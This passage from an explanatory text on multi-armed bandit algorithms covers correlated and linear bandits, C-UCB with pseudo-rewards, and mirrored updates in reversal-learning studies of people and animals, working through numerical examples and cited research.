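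A deterministic rule such as UCB fails the first condition in every round because, given the history, it picks one option with probability 1 and the others with probability 0. For the chosen option, the doubly robust entry is m + (r − m)/1 = r, the reward itself. For the others it is m, because the correction never applies to an option with probability 0. If a model estimates headline B's reward at 0.4, B's entry stays at 0.4 for as long as the site keeps showing A. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list surprising an adversary and getting unbiased estimates as two reasons to randomise.

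UCB works on an ordinary bandit problem without the correction. When means are fixed, the plain average of an option's observed rewards is good enough, and the bonus for a neglected option grows until the learner tries it again. The lack of a correction becomes a problem when someone adds predictions for the options UCB passed over, or wants to use its records later to evaluate a different rule.

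If the site follows UCB for 90% of visitors and picks a headline at random for the rest, each headline has at least a 0.05 probability of being shown, so every prediction gets corrected. But once UCB has settled on B, the random picks still show A to 5% of visitors, which loses an average of 50 clicks per 10,000 visitors.

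## Inferring unchosen values from a known relation between options

Importance weighting gives a learner no information about an option until it picks that option. A learner that knows how its options are related can do better, because each reward also gives it information about the options it did not choose. How much it learns about them depends on whether the relation is a correlation between the means, a set of coefficients that all the options share, or an upper bound on one option's reward given another's.

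### Correlated means

Suppose someone is looking for the best of several fishing spots on a lake. Two spots close together probably have similar catches, so a good day at one suggests that the other is good too.

Suppose the learner starts with a Gaussian belief about each spot's mean catch, measured relative to the lake's average. Each belief has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two spots' mean catches have a correlation of 0.8. Each day's catch is the spot's mean plus random noise with variance 1. The learner fishes at spot 1 and gets a reward of 2.

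Before the learner saw that reward, its variance was 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of spot 1's mean plus the variance of the noise. The noise is independent of spot 2's mean, so the covariance between the reward and spot 2's mean is the covariance between the two means, 0.8. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the best estimate of one given the other is a linear function of the observed quantity, with slope equal to their covariance divided by the observed quantity's variance. The slope is 0.8/2 = 0.4 for spot 2 and 1/2 = 0.5 for spot 1.

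In general, after the learner picks option i and sees reward r, it updates every option j by

μ(j) ← μ(j) + [c(i,j) / (v(i) + s²)] · (r − μ(i))

v(j) ← v(j) − c(i,j)² / (v(i) + s²),

where μ is the value estimate, v its variance, c(i,j) the covariance between the means of i and j, and s² the noise variance. Both estimates respond to the prediction error of the chosen option, but each has its own learning rate. Spot 1's estimate moves to 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and spot 2's to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The variances fall to 0.5 and to 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68.

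The covariance shrinks too, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the next day at spot 1 teaches the learner less about spot 2. If it only ever fishes at spot 1, the variances develop like this:

| Days at spot 1 | Variance of spot 1 | Variance of spot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.36 |

Spot 2's variance cannot fall below 0.36 unless the learner tries spot 2. Its mean equals 0.8 times spot 1's mean plus a part that is independent of spot 1 and has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Srivastava, Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove the same limit for any number of options. However often the learner picks the others, an untried option's variance stays at or above what would remain if the learner knew all the others' means exactly.

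Two days at spot 2 would bring its variance down to 0.33. Because of the floor, even an unlimited number of days at spot 1 would reduce spot 2's variance by less than that. If the learner knew for certain that spot 1's mean was 1.0, there would still be a 37% chance that spot 2 was better.

The learner therefore still needs a bonus for uncertain options. Srivastava and colleagues add a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is the product of the estimate's standard deviation, a slowly growing number z, and a correlation factor, which is the square root of the sum of the option's squared correlations with all the options, including itself. The correlation factor makes the bonus large enough to cover errors that come from the other options' noise. After the first day at spot 1, the remaining correlation is 0.69, so the factor is 1.21. With z = 2, the upper limits are 2.72 for spot 1 and 2.80 for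 spot 2, so the learner goes to spot 2 next, even though its estimate is lower.

Correlation reduces the number of picks needed the most when many options form tight groups. Suppose 100 options fall into ten unrelated groups of ten, the prior variance is 10, the noise variance is 1, and the correlation within a group is 0.99. One pick reduces the variance of the other nine options in its group from 10 to 1.09. Ten picks, one per group, therefore give some information about all 100 options, which would take 100 picks without the correlation.

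Srivastava and colleagues simulated 100 options in a space where rewards changed smoothly from place to place, with an average reward of 30 and a noise variance of 10. When the learner's prior correctly marked the rich regions, adding the correlation between neighbours reduced regret further. They also tried a prior of 30 everywhere, which was right on average but missed the rich and poor regions. Without correlations, this prior did much worse than no prior at all. The learner took about 4,500 rounds to recover and had lost about 35,000 in reward by then. With correlations, the learner did better than with no prior, despite the wrong initial estimates, because a surprisingly high reward raised the estimates for the whole neighbourhood and so could lead it to a rich region that the prior had missed.

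People may benefit in the same way. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) suggests that one of people's main advantages in bandit tasks is their prior experience of how options depend on each other.

Knowing the correlations between options reduces regret mainly early in learning. Once the learner has tried every option many times, its direct observations of each one outweigh anything it can infer from the others, and regret grows logarithmically, as it does without correlations.

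### Shared coefficients

Linear Thompson sampling, from the previous section, is an algorithm for linear bandits. In a linear bandit, an option's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d known features, and the unknown weights are the same for every option. Each reward is evidence about the weights, so it changes the estimate of every option that shares a feature with the chosen one.

The learner keeps a d × d matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. After it picks an option with features x and sees reward r, it computes

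V ← V + x·xᵀ

b ← b + r·x

θ̂ = V⁻¹·b,

and the value estimate of any option with features y is y·θ̂, the sum of its features times the estimated weights. This is ridge regression, an ordinary regression that starts from the assumption that the weights are near zero. *Generalised correlated batched bandits via the ARC algorithm* (2021) writes the same step as a Bayesian update, with V⁻¹ as the covariance of the learner's belief about the weights when the noise variance is 1.

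Suppose a site has three articles and scores each for sport and technology. The sport article has features (1, 0), the technology article (0, 1), and a mixed article (0.8, 0.6). The reward is the time a visitor spends reading, relative to the site's average. The site shows the mixed article and gets a reward of 2. Then b is (1.6, 1.2), and the estimated weights are (0.8, 0.6).

| Article | Features | New estimate | Variance |
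|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (shown) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Sport | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Technology | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.82 |

The mixed and sport articles have the same numbers as the two fishing spots. A linear bandit is a Gaussian bandit in which the covariance between two options is the dot product of their feature lists, here 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

If the site shows only the mixed article, the variance of the sport estimate can't fall below 0.36. Showing the technology article as well removes this floor, because there are only two weights to learn and the two articles together are enough to estimate both. The site can then calculate the sport article's mean as 1.25 times the mixed article's mean minus 0.75 times the technology article's. After 100 showings of each, the variance of the sport estimate is about 0.021, as if the site had shown the sport article 47 times, even though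 it never showed that article. With 10,000 articles and 20 features, showing 20 well-chosen articles is enough to estimate all the others.

### When there are too many features

The standard algorithms, LinUCB and OFUL, pick the option with the highest estimate plus a bonus proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), the option's remaining uncertainty. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, lists their regret as of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. The number of options does not appear in it, while the ordinary bandit rate is √(KT). Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade (2011), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Linear Bandits*, give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(dT ln K) for K options and d√T for infinitely many, and neither rate can be improved in general. Leaving out constants, the factors that multiply √T are:

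| Options | Features | Ordinary bandit, √K | Standard linear, d | Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade, √(d ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 43 |

The d√T guarantee is better than the ordinary one only if d is below √K, so with 100 options the advantage is gone at ten features. The stronger guarantee stops helping when d reaches K/ln K, which is about 22 features for 100 options and about 1,090 for 10,000. A regret bound of d√T is also larger than T until T reaches d², so with 200 features it gives no useful limit on regret for the first 40,000 rounds.

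At the extreme, each option has its own feature, which is 1 for that option and 0 for all the others. The linear relation then holds whatever the means are, but the feature lists of any two options have a dot product of 0, so a reward from one never changes another's estimate. Adding features makes the linear assumption safer but lets the options share less information.

The guarantees also depend on how the set of available options changes. If the sets are all fixed in advance, regret of order √(dT) is possible, ignoring logarithms. But the sets may depend on earlier events, as when a news site's next articles depend on what visitors clicked before. For such cases, Jin proves that the rate rises to d^(3/4)·√T when K is at least d and grows no faster than a power of d, and that no algorithm can do better once T is at least d². With 20 features, the factor multiplying √T is then about 9.5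 instead of 4.5, still less than half the 20 of the standard algorithms. The algorithm that reaches this rate is impractical because it has to enumerate every possible sequence of corrections to its estimates.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that when the set of options changes between rounds, regret must include an additional factor of √(log T), even with very few features. This makes the problem slightly harder than an ordinary bandit with the same small number of options.

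A large d is less harmful if most of the features hardly matter. Valko considers graphs in which linked options have similar means, such as films that appeal to the same people. Any set of values on a graph is a weighted sum of K basic patterns, ranging from ones that barely change between neighbours to ones that change at every link. With these patterns as features, d equals K, which would normally rule out any gain. But if neighbours have similar means, the fast-changing patterns get small weights. The learner can penalise those weights heavily, and its regret then depends on an "effective dimension", roughly the number of patterns that still matter, which is often much smaller than the number of options. This helps a film site, which can't ask a new user to rate every film before recommending one.

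With a fixed, finite set of options, a linear relation usually does not give bounded regret. *Diversity-Preserving K-Armed Bandits, Revisited* (2020) points out that regret must still grow logarithmically on typical sets of this kind. The article example shows why. A site that has settled on the mixed article learns only about one combination of the two weights. To keep checking that the sport article isn't better, it has to keep showing one of the other articles, and each showing adds regret.

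### Pseudo-rewards and C-UCB

Pseudo-rewards, the upper bounds from the first section, can sometimes remove even these checks. The algorithm that uses them is called C-UCB. It keeps a separate record of bounds for the options it did not choose, and leaves their value estimates and counts alone. After t rounds with K options, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues works as follows:

1. It finds the options that it has chosen more than t/K times. Among these, the one with the highest average reward is the leader.
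2. For every other option, it averages the pseudo-rewards implied by the rewards of each frequently chosen option, and keeps the lowest of these averages. This is its tightest upper bound on the option's mean.
3. It leaves out, for this round only, every option whose bound is below the leader's average.
4. It runs UCB1 on the leader and the remaining options. After it sees the reward, it updates the chosen option's average and the pseudo-reward averages of all the others.

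The t/K threshold in step 1 protects the best option, because an average over a few rewards could be far too low by chance, and so could the bounds it implies.

In the example from the first section, option 2 would pay at most 0.7 on average when option 1 pays 0, and at most 0.4 when option 1 pays 1. Suppose that after 100 rounds the learner has chosen option 1 in 80 rounds, with an average reward of 0.6, and option 2 in 20 rounds, with an average of 0.4. UCB1 computes upper confidence bounds of 0.94 for option 1 and 1.08 for option 2, so it tries option 2 again. In C-UCB, option 2's average pseudo-reward is 0.52, as in the first section. This is below option 1's average of 0.6, so C-UCB drops option 2 and picks option 1.

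If option 1's average is p, the bound on option 2 is 0.7 − 0.3p, which is below p whenever p is above 0.54. A lucky run on option 1 can therefore make the learner rule out a better option 2, but only temporarily. If option 1's true mean is 0.4, its average falls below 0.54 as the learner keeps choosing it, and the learner considers option 2 again. The greedy site in the first section could not recover this way.

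An option is competitive if its expected pseudo-reward, computed from the rewards of the best option, is at least as high as the best option's mean. The best option is always competitive. Gupta and colleagues prove that C-UCB chooses each non-competitive option only a bounded number of times, and each competitive option other than the best on the order of log T times. If C of the K options are competitive, only C − 1 options add to regret in the long run, instead of K − 1. If C is 1, regret is bounded.

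The two distributions from the first section give opposite results:

| | Best option and its mean | Other option's expected pseudo-reward | Is the other option competitive? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | Option 1, 0.6 | 0.52 | No | Bounded |
| Second distribution | Option 2, 0.5 | 0.65 | Yes | Logarithmic, as with UCB1 |

In the second row, the learner's upper bound on option 1's expected reward is 0.8 when option 2's reward is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1. Option 2 gives each reward half the time, so the bounds average 0.65. This is above option 2's mean reward of 0.5, so the learner can't rule out option 1.

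The bounds are loose for that distribution, where option 1's true averages are 0.6 and 0.2. Using those averages would have given a bound of 0.4 and made option 1 non-competitive. But the learner doesn't know which distribution it faces, and 0.6 and 0.2 would be too low under the first one, where the true averages are 0.67 and 0.5. Bounds that must hold for every distribution the learner considers possible will be loose for some of them.

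The bound on C-UCB's regret can be large. For the first distribution, the proof allows about 233,000 choices of option 2, a loss of about 47,000 in reward. For UCB1 with the bonus that C-UCB uses, the standard regret bound at the same gap is about 369 over 10,000 rounds. The practical case for C-UCB therefore depends on simulations. Averaged over 100 runs, its regret levelled off under the first distribution while UCB's kept growing, and under the second distribution the two were similar. C-TS, which uses Thompson sampling in the last step, did better than C-UCB.

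A single missing bound can keep an option competitive, and the bounds that matter most are those for rewards that the best option gives often. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, rewards are 0, 1 or 2, and the best option gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for a mean of 1.4. The bounds on one rival are 0.7, 0.8 and unknown, so the learner fills in the maximum, 2, for the last. The rival's expected pseudo-reward is then 0.14 + 0.16 + 1.2 = 1.5, which is above 1.4, so it stays competitive. If the learner knew that the missing bound was 1.8, the total would be 1.38, and the rival would not be competitive. A second rival also has an unknown bound, but for the case in which the best option gives 0. That case has a probability of only 0.2, so filling in 2 contributes just 0.4 to the rival's total of 1.24.

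Sometimes the bounds follow from a known cause of the rewards. *Correlated Multi-armed Bandits with a Latent Random Source* (Gupta, Joshi and Yağan, 2018) assumes that every option's reward is a known function of a hidden state, such as a customer's economic situation, and that only the frequency of each state is unknown. Suppose there are three states. Option 1 pays 1 in the first and 2 in the other two, while option 2 pays 1.5, 0 and 1.5. After ten choices of option 1 that pay 1 three times and 2 seven times, its average is 1.7. A reward of 1 must have come from the first state, where option 2 pays 1.5. A reward of 2 could have come from either of the other states, so the learner assumes the one where option 2 pays more, which is also 1.5. The bound on option 2's average is therefore 1.5, and the learner drops it because 1.5 is less than 1.7. If option 1 paid a different reward in each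 state, every reward would identify the state and reveal what option 2 would have paid, as under full information. Regret is bounded if the best option pays a different reward in each state.

### Tests on films and books

Gupta and colleagues tested C-UCB and C-TS on MovieLens, which has a million film ratings of 1 to 5 stars from 6,040 users. They learned the pseudo-rewards from the half of the data that came from the most active users and tested the algorithms on the other half, so that the test users would differ from the training users, as a new audience might.

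In the first experiment, the options were 18 film genres. For example, the pseudo-reward for comedy given a 2-star drama rating was the average comedy rating among users who had given drama 2 stars. A random 25%, 50% or 70% of these entries were then replaced with 5, the highest rating, as a learner would do for bounds it did not know.

The second experiment used the 50 films with the most ratings as options and added a safety buffer of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6 to every entry. The buffer allows for errors in the averages, which may not hold exactly for a new audience. A third experiment used the 25 poetry books with the most ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and combined both changes.

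| Options | Change to the pseudo-rewards | Competitive options |
|---|---|---|
| 18 genres | 25% of entries set to 5 | 4 |
| 18 genres | 50% set to 5 | 11 |
| 18 genres | 70% set to 5 | 13 |
| 50 films | 0.1 added | 6 |
| 50 films | 0.4 added | 24 |
| 50 films | 0.6 added | 39 |
| 25 poetry books | 10% set to 5, 0.1 added to the rest | 8 |
| 25 poetry books | 30% set to 5, 0.1 added to the rest | 11 |

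C-UCB had lower regret than UCB in all eight settings. The size of the gain depends on how many options the learner can stop exploring. With 25% of the genre entries missing, it has to keep exploring only 3 of the 17 worse genres, and with 70% missing it has to keep exploring 12.

If the averages are exactly right, a buffer of 0.4 raises every option's expected pseudo-reward to 0.4 above its mean, so every film within 0.4 stars of the best one stays competitive. A buffer protects the best option against errors up to the buffer's size, but it also stops the learner from ruling out options whose gap from the best is smaller than the buffer.

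Gupta and colleagues also learned the pseudo-rewards from only 10% of the data. Their algorithms still had lower regret than the ordinary versions in most settings, but C-UCB did no better than UCB with a buffer of 0.6.

Pseudo-rewards can also help a learner identify the best option in fewer trials. If the learner accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the usual algorithms need a number of trials proportional to log(1/δ) for every option. Gupta, Joshi and Yağan (2021), in *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe an algorithm that needs that many only for the competitive options, plus a number of trials that doesn't depend on δ. It found the best of the 18 MovieLens genres in fewer trials than four standard algorithms.

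Bounds between pairs of options can be the wrong way to use a relation when there is a more direct way. *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* (Kaluguri and Karamchandani, 2026) studies a learner that shows an ordered shortlist, which the user goes down until an item seems good. Six items make 120 ordered shortlists of three, many of which share items. Kaluguri and Karamchandani adapted C-UCB by treating each shortlist as an option and estimating pseudo-rewards from what users did, but the adapted algorithm's regret bound was of the same order as for 120 unrelated options. Their own algorithms keep one record per item, so a result for an item counts towards every shortlist that contains it. The regret bound for their general algorithm grows with the number of items times the length of the list, which is 18 here. In simulations of 500,000 rounds, some based on MovieLens genres, these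 algorithms had much lower regret than the adapted C-UCB.

### Why the learner can't discover how outcomes move together

C-UCB cannot learn its pseudo-rewards as it runs, because bandit feedback never includes two outcomes from the same round.

Take the two headlines again, with click rates of 50% for A and 60% for B. These rates are compatible with very different audiences:

| Overlap between the two groups of clickers | Would click on both | Would click on B, among those who would click on A | Would click on B, among those who would not click on A | Would click on at least one |
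|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 50% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| None beyond chance | 30% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| As small as possible | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the click rate is 50% for visitors who see A and 60% for visitors who see B. Any given sequence of choices and rewards therefore has the same probability in each, whatever rule the site uses to choose. After a million visitors, the site could estimate both click rates almost exactly but still could not tell which row is true.

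Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, prove in general that when a learner sees only the payoffs it receives, it can identify the distribution of each option's payoffs, but any joint distribution consistent with those distributions remains possible. In their example, a retailer that sees its profit only at the price it posts can learn how profits vary at each price, but not whether a week that is good for the high price is also good for the low one.

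The lowest upper bound on B that holds in all three rows is 100%, whether or not the user clicks A. With that bound, C-UCB is the same as UCB. The site could lower the bound only by ruling out some of the rows, and it can't do that from its own data.

B has the higher click rate in every row, so a site can find the better headline without knowing which row applies. It does need to know the row to decide whether to personalise. Always showing B gets clicks from 60% of visitors. Showing each visitor a headline they would click on, if there is one, would get clicks from between 60% and 100%, depending on the row. Ordinary bandit data can't determine whether personalising would add nothing or 40 percentage points.

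A similar limit applies to the correlation between the two fishing spots. It describes how the means of such pairs tend to be related across many lakes, and one lake with two spots provides a single pair of means. Even if the learner measured both means perfectly, it could not tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.3. With 100 spots on the same lake, it could compare many pairs and estimate how quickly catches change with distance. A linear relation is easier to check because it gives an exact value for one mean in terms of the others. The site can show the sport article and see whether its average matches 1.25 times the mixed article's minus 0.75 times the technology article's.

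For outcomes in the same round, the learner has to rely on experts or surveys, and Gupta and colleagues suggest several ways to turn a survey into pseudo-rewards:

- With a large survey, the learner can use the average directly. To fill in the bound on B after a click on A, it takes the people who liked A and computes how many of them also liked B.
- With a smaller survey, it can add the standard deviation of those answers. This is very cautious for rewards of 0 or 1, because the result reaches 1, the highest possible reward, as soon as the average is 0.5. Adding the standard error instead would add only 0.05 with 100 answers.
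- If it has a bound that holds with some probability, it can mix that bound with the highest possible reward. A bound of 1.2 that holds with probability 95%, with rewards of up to 2, becomes 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.24.

A relation between options that is learned in one place can be reused in another where the options have different means. This matters because the data that reveal the relation may also reveal the means, leaving a bandit algorithm nothing to learn in the first place. A survey in which everyone rates every option, for example, also gives the mean of each option. Juneja, Fatale and Moharir (2020) discuss this problem in *Correlated Age-of-Information Bandits*, where they use C-UCB to choose among radio channels that physical obstacles can block. Working out which channels each obstacle blocks may also reveal how often each obstacle occurs. Other installations with the same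 equipment have the same obstacles and the same blocked channels, but the obstacles occur at different rates, so the best channel differs from place to place.

Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for advertising. A survey in one city may show that people who like one tennis advertisement tend to like another. A second city may have far fewer tennis fans, so a different advertisement does best there. The company can use the relation from the first city to find the best one with less exploration.

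## Treating two options as opposites

The simplest relation a learner can assume between two options is that they are opposites, so that a success for one counts as a failure for the other. Psychologists often build this assumption into models of how people and animals learn, and people seem to make a similar assumption even when it is false.

After picking A and seeing reward r, the learner makes the ordinary update to Q(A) and also sets

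Q(B) ← Q(B) + α((1 − r) − Q(B)).

When A gives a reward r, the mirrored update treats 1 − r as the reward B would have given. If both estimates start at 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.2, a reward of 1 from A moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. Estimates that sum to 1 at the start continue to do so, so the learner is in effect tracking a single number.

### When the two means sum to one

The average of 1 − r is 1 − μ(A), where μ(A) is A's mean reward. The mirrored update is therefore right on average exactly when the mean rewards of A and B sum to one. This is the known-sum case from the first section, with a sum of 1 instead of 1.1.

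The two options' outcomes in a round need not be opposites. For example, if two independent options pay 0 or 1 with means of 0.8 and 0.2, both pay in 16% of rounds and neither pays in another 16%, so 1 − r is wrong about the other option in almost a third of rounds. But when the learner picks the better option, 1 − r equals 1 in 20% of rounds, which is how often the worse option pays, so a mirrored entry is as informative about an option's mean as a direct observation.

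In *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, Kobzar and Kohn (2022) study any two independent success-or-failure options whose means sum to one. A success on one option carries the same information as a failure on the other, so the learner gains equal information from either option and has no need to explore. Kobzar and Kohn prove that a learner minimizes worst-case regret if it scores each option by its own successes plus the other option's failures and always picks the option with the higher score. A greedy learner that averages all its entries, including mirrored ones, makes the same choices.

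Suppose the two options have means of 0.8 and 0.2. Each round adds one point to the better option's score with probability 0.8 and one to the worse option's with probability 0.2, whichever option the learner picks. The lead is a random walk, and over an endless run the scores are tied for an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 rounds. The worse option is one point ahead for a quarter as many rounds, two points ahead for a quarter of that, and so on, for a total of 0.56 rounds. The learner guesses when the scores are tied, so it picks the worse option 0.83 + 0.56 = 1.39 times on average. Each wrong pick adds 0.6 to its expected regret, which levels off at 0.83. For a gap Δ between the means, the same sum gives 1/(2Δ).

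An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 would lose 300 in reward over 10,000 rounds through its random picks, and would learn nothing from them that it would not have learned without them.

A small gap between the two options is harder to learn. Over T rounds, Kobzar and Kohn's learner has a worst-case regret of about 0.265√T, or 27 over 10,000 rounds. If the gap is much smaller than 1/√T, T rounds are too few to tell the options apart, so the learner does no better than picking each option half the time.

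### Reversal tasks

Mirrored updates are common in models of reversal tasks, where one option is rewarded often and the other seldom, and the experimenter occasionally swaps them without telling the participants. *Predicting change* (Marković, Reiter and Kiebel, 2019) analyses a task in which 22 people chose between two cards for 160 rounds. At any moment, one card won 10 cents with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a card that did not win lost 10 cents. Nobody told the participants that the cards were opposites.

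The mirrored update helps most just after the options swap values. Suppose the learner's estimates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, α is 0.2, and the values then swap. After four more picks of A, its estimate has fallen to about 0.45 on average and the mirrored update has raised B's to about 0.55, so the learner switches. Under the ordinary update, B's estimate would still be 0.2, and A's would fall towards 0.2 but, on average, not below it. The learner would then discover the swap only through bad luck on A or a random pick of B.

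A more exact learner would keep a probability b that A is the good option and 1 − b that B is. If b is 0.5 and A gives a reward, Bayes' rule raises b to 0.8, because a reward from A is four times as likely if A is the good option. If there is a 5% chance that the options swap between rounds, b then falls to 0.77. The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6b for A and 0.8 − 0.6b for B, so the two values always move in opposite directions and sum to one.

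This is called hidden state inference, and the mirrored update approximates it with less computation. The mirrored update changes the values by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, whereas the size of the exact update depends on how sure the learner already is. If A gives four rewards in a row and then starts failing, the exact learner with these numbers prefers B after two failures, while the mirrored learner with α = 0.2 needs three. The mirrored update also can't anticipate a swap, since it reacts only to outcomes. Marković and colleagues found that about a quarter of their participants seemed to have learned roughly when swaps were due and to anticipate them.

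The approximation gets worse when the two means do not sum to one. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024), mice chose between a lever that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that gave a reward 10% of the time, and the levers swapped after 10 to 32 presses of the better one. A mirrored learner that stays on the good lever values it at 0.7 and the bad lever at 0.3, and one that stays on the bad lever values it at 0.1 and the good lever at 0.9. Either way, the learner overestimates the value of the lever it isn't pressing by 0.2 but ranks the two correctly.

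The update also wrongly gives rewards and failures equal weight. A reward is stronger evidence about which lever is good, because it is seven times as likely from the good lever as from the bad one, while a failure is only three times as likely from the bad lever as from the good one. In every session, state inference described the mice's choices better than any ordinary or mirrored learner, and its best version updated its estimate of which lever was good only after rewards. The mice's dopamine response to a reward also depended on whether their previous press, on the other lever, had been rewarded. Under the ordinary update, a press on one lever doesn't affect the estimated value of the other.

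Other researchers have dropped the mirrored update where it does not fit the task. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* describes a macaque task in which the options' values moved in opposite directions but were not exact complements. Its model estimates the chance that a reversal has happened instead of computing one option's value from the other's.

In some tasks the two options have opposite outcomes. In *Spontaneous instrumental avoidance learning in social contexts* (Mennella, Bavard and colleagues, 2022), people chose a chair on either side of two seated strangers, one of whom then looked angry. If they were next to the angry stranger, the other chair would have been further away. Participants could therefore see their forgone outcome, which was exactly 1 − r. A model that learned about both chairs fitted their choices best.

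### Two good options

Now suppose that the options are independent and both good, with means of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. The learner uses the mirrored update and plays A in a fraction f of rounds. In those rounds, A's entries average 0.8 and B's mirrored entries average 0.2. In the other rounds, B's entries average 0.6 and A's average 0.4. Over a long run, the estimates therefore approach

Q(A) = 0.8f + 0.4(1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.4f

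Q(B) = 0.2f + 0.6(1 − f) = 0.6 − 0.4f.

Q(A) is higher only if 0.8f is above 0.2, so only if f is above 1/4.

| Share of rounds on A | Estimate of A (true mean 0.8) | Estimate of B (true mean 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that currently prefers B picks A only through random exploration, in 5% of rounds. Its estimates settle at 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B, so it keeps preferring B, and its own choices reinforce the ranking they produced. Each round on B earns an average of 0.2 less than a round on A, so the learner loses an average of 0.19 per round, or 1,900 over 10,000 rounds.

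With the ordinary update, the same 5% of random picks are enough to move the learner to A, because they bring its estimate of A to 0.8 while its estimate of B stays near 0.6. From then on, the random picks reduce its reward by an average of 0.01 per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds.

Whether the mirrored learner gets stuck depends on its early luck. If it starts with no data, breaks ties at random and averages all its entries, it settles permanently on B in about 20% of runs, according to a random-walk calculation like the earlier one. Once B's score is ten points ahead, the chance that A ever catches up is about 4%.

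More exploration can fix this problem, but it sacrifices a lot of reward. Half of all random picks land on A, so ε must exceed 1/2 for them to raise f above 1/4. Shrinking ε over time, which fixes the ordinary ε-greedy rule, makes this problem worse. UCB doesn't prevent it either if the learner counts mirrored entries as observations. Both options then have the same count, so their bonuses cancel and UCB becomes the greedy rule.

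A high constant learning rate makes the trap easier to escape. With α = 0.1, the estimate of A varies around 0.42 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it often passes 0.5 by chance and the learner escapes. A learner that averages its whole history stays trapped.

The general rule follows from what happens when the learner stays on one option. If that option has mean μ, the learner's estimates approach μ and 1 − μ, and it is content whenever μ is above 1/2. There are three cases:

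- If one mean is above 1/2 and the other is below, the ranking comes out right however the learner divides its rounds. This is why the 70% and 10% levers cause little trouble.
- If both are above 1/2, the learner can settle on either.
- If both are below 1/2, it can't settle on either. With means of 0.4 and 0.2, a greedy learner that averages its entries hovers at the point where the estimates are equal, which puts it on the worse option in a quarter of rounds and costs 500 over 10,000.

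The error comes from the number 1, not from moving the estimates in opposite directions. If the learner knew that the means summed to 1.4, it could use 1.4 − r instead, and it would correctly estimate A's mean as 0.8 even if it only ever played B.

### Inverse updating in people

People make a similar inference about things they have turned down. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* (Biderman and Shohamy, 2021), participants acted as art dealers and chose between pairs of paintings. They later learned which of their chosen paintings had made money at auction, but nothing about the ones they had rejected. They then chose between two rejected paintings, one from a pair where the chosen painting had made money and one from a pair where it had not.

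The 235 participants in the main experiment picked a painting only 43% of the time if they had earlier rejected it in favor of one that made money. They guessed that 39% of these rejected paintings had made money, compared with 54% of those rejected in favor of one that made nothing. The effect appeared in all five experiments, which had 612 participants in total. It was stronger in people who remembered which paintings had been paired, and Biderman and Shohamy suggest that weighing two options against each other links them in memory.

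Sensible guessing doesn't seem to explain the figure. Nobody had told the participants whether the two results in a pair were related, but only 22 of the 235 said they had assumed one painting in each pair would succeed and the other fail, and the figure was still 45% without those 22.

Ben-Artzi and colleagues removed the ambiguity by making the options independent. In their four-card task, described in the first section, people were less likely to pick a card they had just rejected if the card they chose instead had been rewarded (43%, against 49% when it had not). A second group showed the same pattern after passing a quiz on the cards' independence, so misread instructions are unlikely to explain the result.

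The effect was about as large when the cards produced losses instead of gains. It was smaller but still present two rounds later (44% against 46%). If deliberation creates the link, the effect should have been larger when people took longer to choose or when the two cards were closer in value, but it was not. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because people in this task saw each outcome immediately and needed long-term memory less.

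### Four models of the same choices

To find out what produces the effect, Ben-Artzi and colleagues fitted four models to people's choices and tested each on blocks of rounds left out of the fitting. The table shows each model's fit as the total log-probability it assigned to the choices people made, relative to the best model.

| Model | What a reward r for the chosen card does to the rejected card | Fit |
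|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | −114.8 |
| One prediction error | Its value moves by a share of the chosen card's prediction error, with the sign reversed | −73.2 |
| Two prediction errors | Its value moves towards 1 − r, as in the mirrored update | −35.2 |
| Select-reject | A separate value for rejecting it moves towards r | 0 |

The select-reject model keeps two records for each card. S(A) is the value of selecting A, learned from the rounds in which the person chose it. R(A) is the value of rejecting A, learned from the rounds in which the person passed it over. Both move towards the reward the person actually received, so nobody has to turn a reward upside down. When B and C are on offer, the value of picking C is

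ω · S(C) + (1 − ω) · R(B),

where ω is the weight on the card's own record. At ω = 1 this is the baseline model.

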